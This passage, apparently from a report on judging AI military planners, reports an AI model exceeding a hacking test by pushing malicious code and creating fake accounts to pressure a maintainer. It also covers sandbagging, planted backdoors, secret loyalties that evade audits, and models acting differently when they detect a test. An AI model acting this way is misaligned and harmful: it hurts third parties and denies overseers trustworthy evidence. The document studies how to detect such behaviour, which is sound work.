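Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) later found, in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, that models with fewer contradictions also made more accurate forecasts, although some checks were much more informative than others. They then built a forecaster that adjusted its answers to remove contradictions. It did better on the checks it was adjusting for, but not on others, and its forecasts became no more accurate. A staff should therefore keep some of its checks secret from the planner's developers, because a planner trained to pass them could do so without producing better plans.

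For the strait plan, the staff could ask the planner for four numbers in separate sessions. Suppose it estimates a 70 percent chance that the plan succeeds and a 60 percent chance that the enemy moves missiles to the island. It also estimates that the plan has a 75 percent chance of success if the enemy moves them and a 40 percent chance if not. The last three numbers imply an overall chance of 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.40, which is 61 percent. If the 70 percent figure is the mistaken one, the force should keep the airfield, because the planner gave the best plan for holding it a 64 percent chance.

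The staff could also make the problem harder, for example by adding an enemy submarine, and check whether the planner's estimate of the chance of success rises. If it does, something is wrong. Fluri and colleagues found a similar error when they had GPT-3.5 Turbo decide on bail. In 78 of 1,560 cases, it refused bail to a suspect but granted it to the same suspect with a worse criminal record.

These checks would miss any mistake that the planner makes consistently. If its answers all rest on the false assumption that launchers on the island cannot return to the strait overnight, those answers may be entirely consistent with each other.

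### An enemy trained to beat the plan

Adversarial testing searches for an opponent that makes a system fail. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues used it against KataGo, the Go program whose analysis supports AlphaGo's move 37. They trained an attacking program on thousands of games against a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker could see how KataGo's network would respond to any position, but not the network's inner workings.

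The first attacker tricked KataGo into ending games too early, and won 99.9 percent of them when KataGo played without looking ahead. That trick depended on the scoring rules for computer Go, and a simple ban on early passing defeated it. The researchers then trained a second attacker, using about 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo. It got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. It won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games against a KataGo that searched 4,096 positions per move, enough to play far better than any human. When KataGo searched ten million positions per move, the attacker still won 72 percent of 50 games. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 percent until shortly before it lost the ring, often until the move before.

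The attacker played Go so poorly that amateurs beat it. A Go expert on the research team learned its strategy by studying its games, then won more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo program online without computer help. So people can understand and exploit an error in a system whose good moves they cannot follow.

KataGo's developer added examples of the attack to its training, and newer versions learned to beat the original attacker. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence by training the attacker further, and the attacker's win rate climbed back from zero to 92 percent. The study then put a Go program through nine rounds of alternating attack and defence, after which a newly trained attacker beat it 90 percent of the time. A program with a different type of neural network lost 78 percent of its games against an attacker.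 The defences did make attacks take more computation. More search also helped, and after the nine rounds the attacker won only 42 percent of games when the program searched 65,536 positions per move. But each defence worked much better against the attacks used in training than against new ones.

A staff could train a simulated enemy solely to keep the strait closed until day 60, and let it practise against the strait plan. Suppose it learns to put dummy launchers on the abandoned island and keep the real ones on the coast. The planner's forecast for day 20 would appear to come true while the plan failed. An intelligence officer could understand this trick in a minute, ask whether the real enemy has dummy launchers, and have the planner try again with dummies in the simulation.

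The simulated enemy can practise against the exact plan, which a real enemy may not be able to do. A trick that depends on knowing about the withdrawal in advance is therefore less worrying than one that any competent enemy might try. But keeping the plan secret gives only partial protection. The ring attack also worked, though much less often, against Go programs that the attacker had never trained on, and people later used it to beat several of them.

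The simulation limits this method too. The first Go attacker exploited a scoring rule, and a simulated enemy might win through a software quirk that has no equivalent at sea. If the simulation contains no allies, the search also cannot reveal that the withdrawal turns an ally against the war. A plan may still be unsound even if the search finds no way to defeat it. Go players, including professionals, had used KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before they did.

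### A second planner

The commander could also ask a second AI planner whether giving up the airfield improves the chance of success. Suppose that each planner gets such yes-or-no questions wrong 10 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 percent, of the time. If the second planner shares half of the first one's errors, both will be wrong 5 percent of the time. Over 1,000 questions, this gives:

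| | Both right | They disagree | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 810 | 180 | 10 |
| Half of the errors shared | 850 | 100 | 50 |

If the planners' errors are independent, they agree on 820 answers and are wrong on 10 of those, so an agreed answer has a 1.2 percent chance of being wrong. If they share errors, they agree on 900 answers and are wrong on 50, or 5.6 percent. The second planner then reduces the risk from 10 percent to only 5.6 percent, but a commander who assumed the errors were independent would think it was 1.2 percent.

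Engineers met this problem decades ago in software. Some systems run several separately written programs and compare their outputs, on the assumption that different programmers make different mistakes. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that assumption. Students at two universities, working separately, wrote 27 programs to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Of these, 23 were right on more than 99.9 percent of a million tests. But several programs failed on the same test substantially more often than expected by chance, and in some tests eight failed together. Knight and Leveson suspected that people make the same mistakes because some parts of a problem are harder than others. When they asked the students which parts had been difficult, the answers were very similar.

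*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with about 115 if their errors had been independent. Many made the same geometry mistake, using the circle that passes through three points where they needed the smallest circle that contains them. Even so, taking the majority answer of three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Comparison is therefore worth doing even when errors overlap, but multiplying the error rates together would underestimate how often programs fail at the same time.

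Language models share errors as well. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models both answered a question wrong on one multiple-choice set, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, against 33 percent for random guessing. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when different companies had built them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as their abilities improve. A commander who wanted two planners would naturally choose the two best, which are more likely to make the same mistakes.

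Adding more models helps less than one would expect from their number. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine AI judges gave about as much information as two independent judges. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was right 84.3 percent of the time, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that all 67 models tested failed on the same 5.2 percent of mathematics problems. That was about 2.5 times the share predicted from the overlap in failures between pairs of models, though it rests on only 17 problems.

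Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the chance that two systems are both wrong. If their error rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂ and the correlation between their errors is ρ, it is

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

If two planners are each wrong 10 percent of the time and their errors have correlation ρ, both are wrong at once with probability 0.01 + 0.09ρ. The 5 percent in the example therefore corresponds to a correlation of 0.44. When Gorbett and colleagues had pairs of models judge true and false statements, the average correlations ranged from about 0.25 to 0.42, depending on the method and the pairing. With correlations in that range, both planners would be wrong at once about 3 to 5 percent of the time. Choosing models from different families lowered the correlation but made little difference to how often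 both accepted the same false statement.

All these experiments used questions with known answers, and nobody has measured how often two campaign planners make the same mistake. The overlap could be larger than in the experiments, because both planners might rely on the same intelligence reports and simulation. If the reports list 12 enemy launchers when there are 30, both planners may recommend the withdrawal for the same wrong reason. They would also share any fault in their instructions, such as leaving out the airfield's value after day 60. A second planner would therefore be most useful if it used a different simulation and a separate estimate of the enemy's forces, even if the same company built both planners.

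Disagreement between the planners is easier to act on than agreement, because at least one of them must be wrong. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that turned its signals red when its two programs gave different results. The force in the strait plan has a similar option until day 12, because it can stay on the island while the staff finds out where the planners differ. After the withdrawal, it has no equally safe way to wait.

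### What it means to find nothing

Suppose the commander's confidence that the planner's 70 percent estimate is right, *q*, is 0.5. If the strait plan would have a 20 percent chance of success when the estimate is wrong, *q* must be above 0.6 for it to beat the staff's own plan. The staff then applies every check and finds no error. If the checks would expose half of all serious errors and never reject a sound plan, *q* rises to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.25), or 0.67, and the strait plan is the better choice. If they would expose only a fifth, *q* rises to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.4), or 0.56, and the staff's plan is still better.

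The staff could estimate that share by planting errors. Someone outside the team would alter 20 other AI plans, for example by removing a tanker flight, changing the number of launchers or making the simulated enemy too passive. They would then count how many of the changes the team found. The estimate would probably be too optimistic, because people can plant only the kinds of error they have thought of. It would also cover only unintentional errors, since a planner with a hidden objective might give its most careful answers when it detects a test.

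## Can a superior plan be told from one that serves a hidden objective?

Checking a plan's arithmetic, looking for contradictions and testing it against simulated enemies expose a planner's unintended mistakes. These checks are much less useful against a planner that is misleading the staff. The strait plan's orders would read the same whether the plan was the best way to open the strait or the planner was helping the enemy get the airfield.

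### Where a hidden objective could come from

Developers train AI systems by rewarding outputs that score well, so a system may learn to pursue a high score instead of what the developers wanted. A planner trained on officers' ratings might learn to write plans that officers like. If the officers also gave it lower ratings whenever it admitted this, it would learn not to admit it, and nobody would have intended either result.

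The best recent evidence of training gone wrong is an accident in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was testing the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model. The task was to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, but the model also had access to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations. In the worst run it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI reports that no real-world harm resulted.

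In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) suspect that training had favoured completing tasks over respecting limits, but they call their evidence relatively indirect because they knew little about how Anthropic had trained the model. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also attributes the behaviour to a "willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task". This is quite different from a secret aim, because Mythos 5 was still trying to do its assigned task. A planner with the same fault might open the strait by means the commander had forbidden, and describe them as permitted.

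An enemy could tamper with a model's training text. Much of it comes from the internet, where anyone can publish documents that teach the model a backdoor, a link between a trigger phrase and a harmful response. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) cites a 2025 finding that about 250 such documents are enough to implant a backdoor in models with up to 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. But a backdoor is a crude way to make a planner lose a campaign, because the planner would have to recognise the right campaign, which the enemy could not describe in advance.

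Insiders and suppliers control the training, so they could aim for more than a backdoor. Lamerton and Roger study secret loyalties, in which a model covertly advances the interests of a person or organisation and otherwise works normally. They trained versions of Qwen, an open model, to encourage users towards violence or sabotage that would benefit one politician, but only if the user already held extreme views that favoured him. The models did so in about 70 percent of conversations that met this condition, compared with at most 2.5 percent of similar conversations that did not and at most 1 percent of those about a different politician.

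A simple backdoor took hold in fewer than 1,000 training examples, while the loyalty took much longer. This suggests that a few planted web pages are unlikely to give a planning model a secret loyalty, and that a customer should worry more about people inside the supplier. However, Lamerton and Roger used small models and built the loyalty in deliberately. Their work shows that a secret loyalty is possible, but not how common one might be.

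### Why good results may prove nothing

Bayes' rule describes how evidence should change a belief. Let *H* mean that the planner has a hidden objective, *L* that it is loyal, and *E* some piece of evidence. Then

P(*H*|*E*)/P(*L*|*E*) = P(*E*|*H*)/P(*E*|*L*) × P(*H*)/P(*L*)

The last fraction is the odds of a hidden objective before the evidence, and the fraction on the left is the odds afterwards. The middle fraction compares how likely the evidence was with a hidden objective and without one. If it was equally likely in both cases, the middle fraction is 1 and the odds stay the same.

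Suppose the commander initially sees a 2 percent chance that the planner serves a hidden objective, and the planner then produces 50 good plans. A loyal planner of that skill would have produced them, and so would a disloyal one that was waiting for a decisive moment, because a bad plan before then might have exposed it. The commander should therefore still put the chance at 2 percent, and another 500 good plans would not reduce it.

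Good results are evidence against clumsier kinds of sabotage. Suppose the commander thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the planner is loyal, a 5 percent chance that it sabotages one plan in ten at random, and a 5 percent chance that it is waiting to sabotage a later plan. A random saboteur has only a 12 percent chance of producing 20 good plans in a row, so after such a run the probability of random sabotage falls to 0.6 percent. The probability that the planner is waiting rises slightly, to 5.2 percent.

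The proposal to give up the airfield is evidence too. If a loyal planner had a 10 percent chance of proposing it and a planner serving the enemy had a 50 percent chance, the commander's suspicion should rise from 2 percent to about 9 percent. But nobody can measure those two chances. A careful saboteur might avoid anything so conspicuous and hide the damage in a plan that the staff liked. If the two chances are equal, the commander's suspicion should stay at 2 percent.

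Seeing enemy missiles on the island by day 20, as the plan forecasts, would not show whether the planner is loyal either. A loyal planner might be counting on the move to draw launchers away from the strait, but the enemy would probably also put missiles there if the planner were secretly working for him and had handed him the island.

How much suspicion a commander can accept depends on how bad a betrayal would be. Suppose an open strait is worth 1, a closed one is worth 0, and a disloyal planner's plan always leaves the strait closed. If the 70 percent estimate is right whenever the planner is loyal, the strait plan beats the staff's 50 percent as long as the chance of disloyalty is below 29 percent. But a disloyal planner could also arrange the loss of most of the fleet. If it would do so, and the commander counts that outcome as −5, the limit falls to 3.5 percent.

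This argument assumes a nearly perfect deceiver, which must recognise the decisive moment and leave no trace of its objective outside the final plan. Experiments have tested how well people and AI systems can do this.

### Chess with lying advisers

*Deception Chess*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a small test in which Alex, an amateur, played against a chess computer with advice from three other players, two of whom were secretly trying to make him lose. He knew that some of the advice was dishonest, but not whose. The four discussed the moves in a group chat for about two and a half hours.

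Alex won. Afterwards he was 70 percent confident that one of the liars had been the honest adviser. That liar had planned to "be almost entirely honest, build trust, and betray him later", but the computer played so badly that the game ended before the liar had much chance to betray Alex. The liar thought another 15 moves would probably have been enough.

This liar once tried to talk Alex out of the move that the liar himself thought was best, by making up a risk that the queen could get trapped. A chess engine later showed that the risk was real, so the lie had improved Alex's position. Later the honest adviser proposed a sacrifice that he thought would lead to an easily won endgame, but Alex rejected it because it looked suspicious. The strait plan would look suspicious for much the same reason.

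Alex judged the moves instead of the advisers, and he avoided risky positions even when the advisers strongly recommended them. This let him win without knowing who was lying, because he could see for himself whether a move left him better off. The commander cannot judge the withdrawal this way. A commander who copied Alex's caution would reject the strait plan whether or not the planner was loyal.

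The organiser ran only two games, and the advisers were not much stronger than Alex. The result is mildly encouraging about avoiding bad advice, but it suggests that identifying the person who gives it is difficult.

### Searching a model for a planted objective

An auditing game goes further, because the investigators examine the adviser itself. One group gives a model a secret objective, and other groups try to find it. In a game that Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran in 2025, the model had learned to exploit flaws in the program that scored its answers during training, and to conceal this. Four teams looked for the objective, and *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three found it. Those three could examine the model's internal workings and training data, while the fourth could only converse with it.

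A later game was harder because it included innocent models. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, meaning that they hid some of their ability during tests. The other three were harmless but had odd habits, such as using too many double negatives. In 160 person-hours, the investigators classified only one model correctly, missing one sandbagger and accusing all three harmless models. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models further, they got two of the five right, slightly worse than guessing would have done on average.

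Training a sandbagging model on a single correct answer restored its full performance, but the same training sometimes improved harmless models too, so the test can lead to false accusations. These may be the more relevant failure for a military staff, because an opaque planner will produce many strange recommendations, and investigators who treat strangeness as a sign of disloyalty will reject good planners.

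Lamerton and Roger tested how much an investigator needs to know in advance. They examined their secretly loyal models with five techniques, such as asking the model directly or writing the first words of its reply for it. The table shows the highest detection rate any technique reached on any of the three main models.

| What the investigator knew | Highest detection rate |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
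| Models can be secretly loyal to someone | 0% |
| The situation in which the loyalty appears | 0% |
| Whom the model serves | 17% |

The last row is closer to a military staff's position, because the staff could at least guess that a treacherous planner would serve the enemy. But a planner might also serve its manufacturer, an ally or a faction at home. Even when the investigators knew the right name, two of the five techniques found nothing on these models, and the most successful one, asking directly, worked in about one attempt in six.

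To compare methods on a larger scale, Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country. They also trained the models to confess much less often. An AI agent then investigated each model, with ten guesses at its hidden behaviour. It found the behaviour 35.5 percent of the time through conversation alone and 58 percent with its best tool, which used another AI model to produce many varied prompts.

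Tools for looking inside the models helped less, raising the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on some of the easier models and making almost no difference on others. This may be due as much to the investigator, a small model that often failed to use the evidence its tools gave it, as to the tools. Human teams with more time did better in Anthropic's game. Taylor and colleagues also found that probes, simple programs that look for signs of deception in a network's internal activity, correctly flagged one sandbagger across many tasks, but they flagged harmless models too.

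All these objectives were artificial. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out that results depend on how researchers plant a behaviour, and that success with planted behaviour may not carry over to behaviour that arises naturally. An objective that developed over years of training might be hard to separate from the planner's knowledge of war, or it might be easier to find because the planner would have to reason about it.

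### Getting a planner to report what it knows

If the planner knows that the withdrawal will help the enemy, the simplest course would be to get it to say so. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described the difficulty of doing this in a 2021 report for the Alignment Research Center, and called the problem eliciting latent knowledge. Latent knowledge is information that a system uses but does not report. In their example, a thief takes a diamond from a vault and puts a picture of it in front of the security camera. The AI system guarding the vault might know about the picture, but the owners, watching through the camera, still see what looks like the diamond.

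The owners could train the system to answer questions truthfully by rewarding correct answers, but they can mark only the answers they are able to check. The system would get full marks whether it answered from its own information or predicted what its owners would conclude from the evidence they have. The two methods give different answers only when the owners are wrong, and then the owners would mark the false answer as correct.

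Suppose a staff trains the strait planner on 1,000 questions about fuel, distances and past battles until it answers all of them correctly. The staff then asks whether the enemy's launchers could return from the island overnight. If the planner has learned to report its own conclusions, it answers yes. If it has learned to give the answer the staff would believe, it answers no, because the staff's intelligence reports say the launchers could not return. Either planner would have answered the 1,000 training questions correctly, so the staff can't tell from those answers which one it has.

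Järviniemi and colleagues showed how far a model's answers can differ from its actions. They returned Mythos 5 to the point just before its attack, replaced the real internet with simulated tools, and added facts to the summary of its work so far indicating that the software maintainer was a real person outside the test. With about four of these facts added, the model usually said, when asked separately, that an attack would be harmful and outside its task. But it attacked in every run, even with all 16 facts added. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

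Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in circumstances where, when asked separately, they said an attack would harm real people. Asking separately can therefore bring out information that a model is not acting on. A staff could describe the withdrawal to a fresh copy of the planner and ask who would benefit, without mentioning that the planner had proposed it. But Järviniemi and colleagues could recognise a true answer because they already knew that the maintainer was real, while the staff would be asking without knowing the answer.

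The direction of a planner's errors might be more revealing than its answers. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked models whether the maintainer was real, every clearly invalid argument they found supported the conclusion that he was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. A staff could look for the same pattern. If each error in the planner's estimates was equally likely to go either way, 12 errors would all make the withdrawal look better only about once in 4,000 times, so chance would be a poor explanation if the staff found that result.

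The pattern would still not be proof, because a loyal planner that compares hundreds of options and picks the one with the highest estimate will also tend to pick one it has overestimated. The staff should check whether the planner overestimated the withdrawal more than its other top choices. If so, the staff have a reason to investigate the planner as well as the plan.

### When a planner recognises the test

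A hidden objective is harder to find if the planner knows when someone is looking for it. Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models on 100 simulated hacking tasks and measured how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60 percent of runs. Of two newer Anthropic models, Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3 percent of runs and Opus 5.5 in none.

This could be a large improvement in training, or the newer Anthropic models may have acted differently because they suspected a test. Mythos 5 mentioned in only 2 percent of runs that its alignment might be under test, and the newer models raised the possibility far more often. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about which explanation is right. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently credit better alignment.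 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked in 32 percent of runs, but in 89 percent it also stated that its tool results were fabricated, so it might have behaved differently with real ones.

A model can also recognize a test without this appearing in its written reasoning. Anthropic had investigators examine the internal activity of its models during automated audits. In 43 percent of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, they found awareness of a test that was connected to a definite choice, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. The post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports these figures and complains that Anthropic did not say how the choices changed.

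Suppose a commander thinks there is a 5 percent chance that a planner is disloyal, and a realistic test would expose four out of five disloyal planners that did not recognise it as a test. If none recognise it, a clean result lowers that chance to about 1 percent. If three-quarters recognise it and behave well, the test exposes only one in five, and a clean result lowers the chance to about 4 percent. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) found no confirmed sabotage of safety research in four leading models, but how reassuring that is depends on how often the models recognised that they were being tested.

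Access to a model's internals may be most valuable for answering this question. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) proposes training probes to predict from internal activity whether a model is in a test or in real use. If the probes succeed, the model may be able to use the same information, and the staff should give less weight to good behaviour in tests. The staff could at least send exercises through the same channels and in the same format as real operations. But the model would still usually be right if it assumed every request was an exercise until a war was in the news.

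Anthropic's risk assessment faces the same problem. In its *Risk Report* (2026), the company judges severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed to be very unlikely, and lists among the report's limitations that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reviewed the argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

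A military force would buy an AI planner because it was better at planning campaigns than the force's officers. The force therefore could not also rely on METR's main reason for considering an AI safe, which was its limited ability.

### What a military customer would need from its supplier

The training data would be one of the most useful things to have. Lamerton and Roger gave an AI monitor random samples of 100 conversations from their training sets, and it picked out poisoned examples even when they made up about 3% of the data, the lowest share tested, though it was less precise at lower shares. If an enemy had slipped 250 documents into 100 million, a sample of 100 would have about a 1 in 4,000 chance of containing one. A customer would therefore have to screen all the data and need records of where each part came from and who had changed it.

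It would also need a fixed copy of the planner, so that the version it tested was the one that would plan the campaign. Its investigators should be able to inspect that copy's internals, compare it with earlier training versions and, as the investigators in the sandbagging game did, train it further. The supplier should keep these records during training and store copies with someone else, because an insider who could plant a loyalty could probably also edit the records afterwards.

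Outside evaluators have only recently begun to get this kind of access. Jurkovic and colleagues based their review solely on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication, although it removed nothing. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the company gave six METR staff almost the same access to its internal tools as its own risk assessors have. The next month, METR assessed how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind them (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). A commander could accept redactions in a public report, but the force's own investigators would need to see everything.

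They would also need the skill to use it. *AI Integrity* (2026), which discusses backdoors and secret loyalties, argues that the US government should build its own capacity to evaluate models, with dedicated staff. Without that capacity, an armed force would have to rely on the supplier's investigators to rule out a loyalty the supplier might have built in.

### Commanders also trust people

Commanders already depend on subordinates whose motives they cannot inspect. A patient traitor on the staff would also have an excellent record, and Bayes' rule applies equally to him. John Cairncross, for example, smuggled decrypts to the Soviet Union while working in Hut 3 at Bletchley Park and appearing loyal. It seems unfair to demand proof of loyalty from a planner when no army demands it from its officers.

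This is a good answer to anyone who wants certainty. But armed forces have centuries of experience with officers and know that very few betray their own side, so they can start with little suspicion. They have no comparable record for AI planners. Armed forces can also interview people who have known an officer for 20 years, and an officer usually has a family, a career, and friends on the ships he or she would be betraying.

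Officers also have to explain their plans. If a chief of operations proposed giving up an essential airfield and could not say why, a commander would refuse, however good the officer's record. Commanders mostly trust subordinates with plans that other people can check. And a disloyal officer serves at one headquarters, whereas a force might run copies of the same planner at all of them. A hidden objective could then affect every campaign at once, and having a second copy review the plan would not help.

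In some ways a planner is easier to investigate than a person. If its supplier allows it, investigators can return a planner to the point before a decision, change one fact and watch what it does, 25 times over, as Järviniemi and colleagues did with Mythos 5. They can also read everything it learned from. Neither is possible with an officer. A planner open to both checks might eventually deserve as much trust as a well-vetted officer. A planner that the force could only talk to would be more like a brilliant adviser on loan from a foreign company, who recommends leaving the island and has never been wrong, but will not discuss his past.

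## How long a track record would an AI strategist need when wars are rare?

A good track record cannot rule out a hidden objective, because a patient saboteur would also have a good record. A loyal planner may still be a poor strategist, but judging its skill by the results of its earlier campaigns would take more campaigns than any armed force fights.

### What a run of successes proves

Suppose an AI planner has planned five campaigns, all successful. A planner with a true success rate of 55 percent would do this about one time in 20, because 0.55⁵ is about 0.05, and a worse planner would do it less often. Statisticians therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the true rate is at least 55 percent. After *n* successes and no failures, this lower bound is 0.05^(1/*n*).

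| Successes in a row | Lower bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 59 | 95% |

A single failure makes the required track record much longer. Nine successes in ten campaigns give a lower bound of 61 percent on the planner's success rate, compared with 74 percent for ten in ten. A planner that has failed once needs 93 campaigns instead of 59 to raise that bound to 95 percent.

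Few good planners would have an unbroken record anyway. The AI planner gives the strait plan a 70 percent chance, and if its estimates are right, plans like that should fail three times in ten. What the commander wants to know is whether the planner does better than the staff. Let *p*₀ be the staff's success rate and *p*₁ the planner's. The number of campaigns needed to tell them apart is about

((1.645√(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.842√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)))/(*p*₁ − *p*₀))²

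In the sample-size calculation, 1.645 limits to 5 percent the chance of preferring an AI planner that is no better than the human staff, and 0.842 gives an 80 percent chance of recognising one that is better. If the staff succeeds in 50 percent of campaigns, it takes about 150 independent campaigns to show that a planner with a 60 percent success rate is better, and about 37 for a planner with a 70 percent rate. Both figures assume that the staff's success rate is already known. If the force also had to measure that rate, comparing 60 with 50 percent would take about 300 campaigns planned by the AI and another 300 planned by the staff.

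A commander can act on much less evidence than this. Suppose the planner's 70 percent plans succeed either 70 percent of the time or only 20 percent, and the commander thinks both equally likely. One success in a comparable campaign would multiply the odds that the higher rate is correct by 0.7/0.2, or 3.5. The commander's confidence in that rate would rise from 50 to 78 percent, above the 60 percent at which the strait plan becomes the better choice. One failure would lower it to 27 percent. A single campaign changes the commander's confidence this much only because the two rates are so far apart. If the possible rates were 70 and 50 percent, one success would raise it only to 58 percent.

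Comparable campaigns are also hard to find. Most of a planner's plans would presumably look sensible, and success with those is weak evidence about a plan that the staff thinks is wrong. If the staff objected to one plan in ten, the planner would have to produce 370 plans to yield 37 disputed ones, and the force would have to carry those out despite the objections.

### How many wars there are

Political scientists often rely on the Correlates of War Project's *COW War Data, 1816–2007* (2010). In *A Revised Look at Interstate Wars, 1816–2007*, Stam, Reiter and Horowitz (2014) count 95 wars between states in that dataset, or about one every two years worldwide. At that rate, a track record of 150 wars would take about 300 years to build, even if the same planner advised one side in every war. Stam and colleagues also found that more than 30 percent of the entries needed a correction to at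 least one basic fact, such as who took part or how the war ended, so it may be unclear whether to count a war as a success.

One war can contain many campaigns, but counting them separately adds less evidence than their number suggests. The Correlates of War Project also publishes a version of its data that breaks large wars into contests between pairs of states. A state can win one of these contests and still lose the war, as Germany did when it defeated Poland in 1939 but lost the Second World War. However, campaigns in the same war share enemies, allies and equipment, so they tend to succeed or fail together. If the results of *m* campaigns have an average correlation of ρ, they contain about as much information as *m*/(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ) independent ones. Ten campaigns with a correlation of 0.5 count as fewer than two independent ones.

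Wars also differ, so a planner that had won three land wars against weak neighbours would have shown little about its ability to open a strait. Wilcox and Metcalf note that the historian Lawrence Freedman studied command decisions since the Korean War and found no meaningful pattern in them. Armed forces therefore have to judge planners partly on evidence other than their record in war.

### A wargame with a disputed result

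A wargame against people tests whether a plan can beat officers who are trying to defeat it. But the players are seldom the real enemy, and the result depends on the umpires.

In the summer of 2002 the US military spent $250 million on Millennium Challenge, a three-week exercise that combined real units with computer simulation. *Millennium Challenge* (Zenko, 2015) describes how the Blue team, playing American forces in 2007, sent an ultimatum to a Red team that most people took to represent Iraq or Iran. Red's commander, the retired Marine general Paul Van Riper, struck first with missiles from land, merchant ships and low-flying aircraft, and with speedboats full of explosives. He sank 19 American ships, including an aircraft carrier, in perhaps ten minutes.

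The controllers put the ships back in the game. Real troops were waiting to practise a landing and had only a 36-hour window to do it. The controllers later forbade Red to fire on Blue's transport aircraft and told it to put its air defences in the open. Blue then achieved most of its aims.

Van Riper's account, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), adds that the controllers officially counted only four ships as destroyed, a number they reached by working back from the fewest ships Blue needed to carry on. A fault in the simulation had stopped Blue from shooting down air-launched missiles, but when a retired naval officer removed all the hits from those missiles, the change saved only one ship. Later, Blue could not gather enough strength to take four disputed islands, so the controllers had Red surrender two of them.

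Some participants still drew conclusions from the result. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Expeditionary Test*, the general who led the air component says stealth aircraft managed to "kick down the door" of Red's air defences. But Van Riper's report reproduces instructions for Red's missile batteries to switch on their radars and absorb the expected strikes.

The organisers had a reasonable defence, since they had dozens of initiatives to test and thousands of people taking part. "You can't stop the entire game when one side gets too clever," an officer said, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. Zenko also warns that most accounts rely on Van Riper's version. But the U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report* calls the exercise the most realistic assessment of its concepts to date, though Zenko points out that it also admits "the end state was scripted".

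Restarting made sense for training. In a track record, though, the exercise should count as a defeat for Blue, and everything after the restart as practice. An office that wanted its AI planner to pass could record the same three weeks as a victory. To prevent this, the force should write down what counts as success before a game begins, and count only the first result.

### AI umpires and AI enemies

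AI could make it practical to play wargames in large numbers. War Room (2026), the U.S. Army War College's online journal, reports that some seminars there have used language models to speed up umpiring. But an AI umpire may rule differently on the same move. In *Thumb on the scale*, Epstein (2026) had AI umpires judge each of 378 moves from nine games twice, with the same dice rolls. Umpires that set the odds themselves changed 14 to 16 percent of the outcomes on the second run, while umpires that started from a rulebook and could adjust its odds changed 3 to 6 percent. A planner could therefore win a close game and lose the rerun without changing its plan. The rulebook makes results more repeatable, but Epstein did not test which rulings were correct, and a bad rulebook would produce consistently wrong ones.

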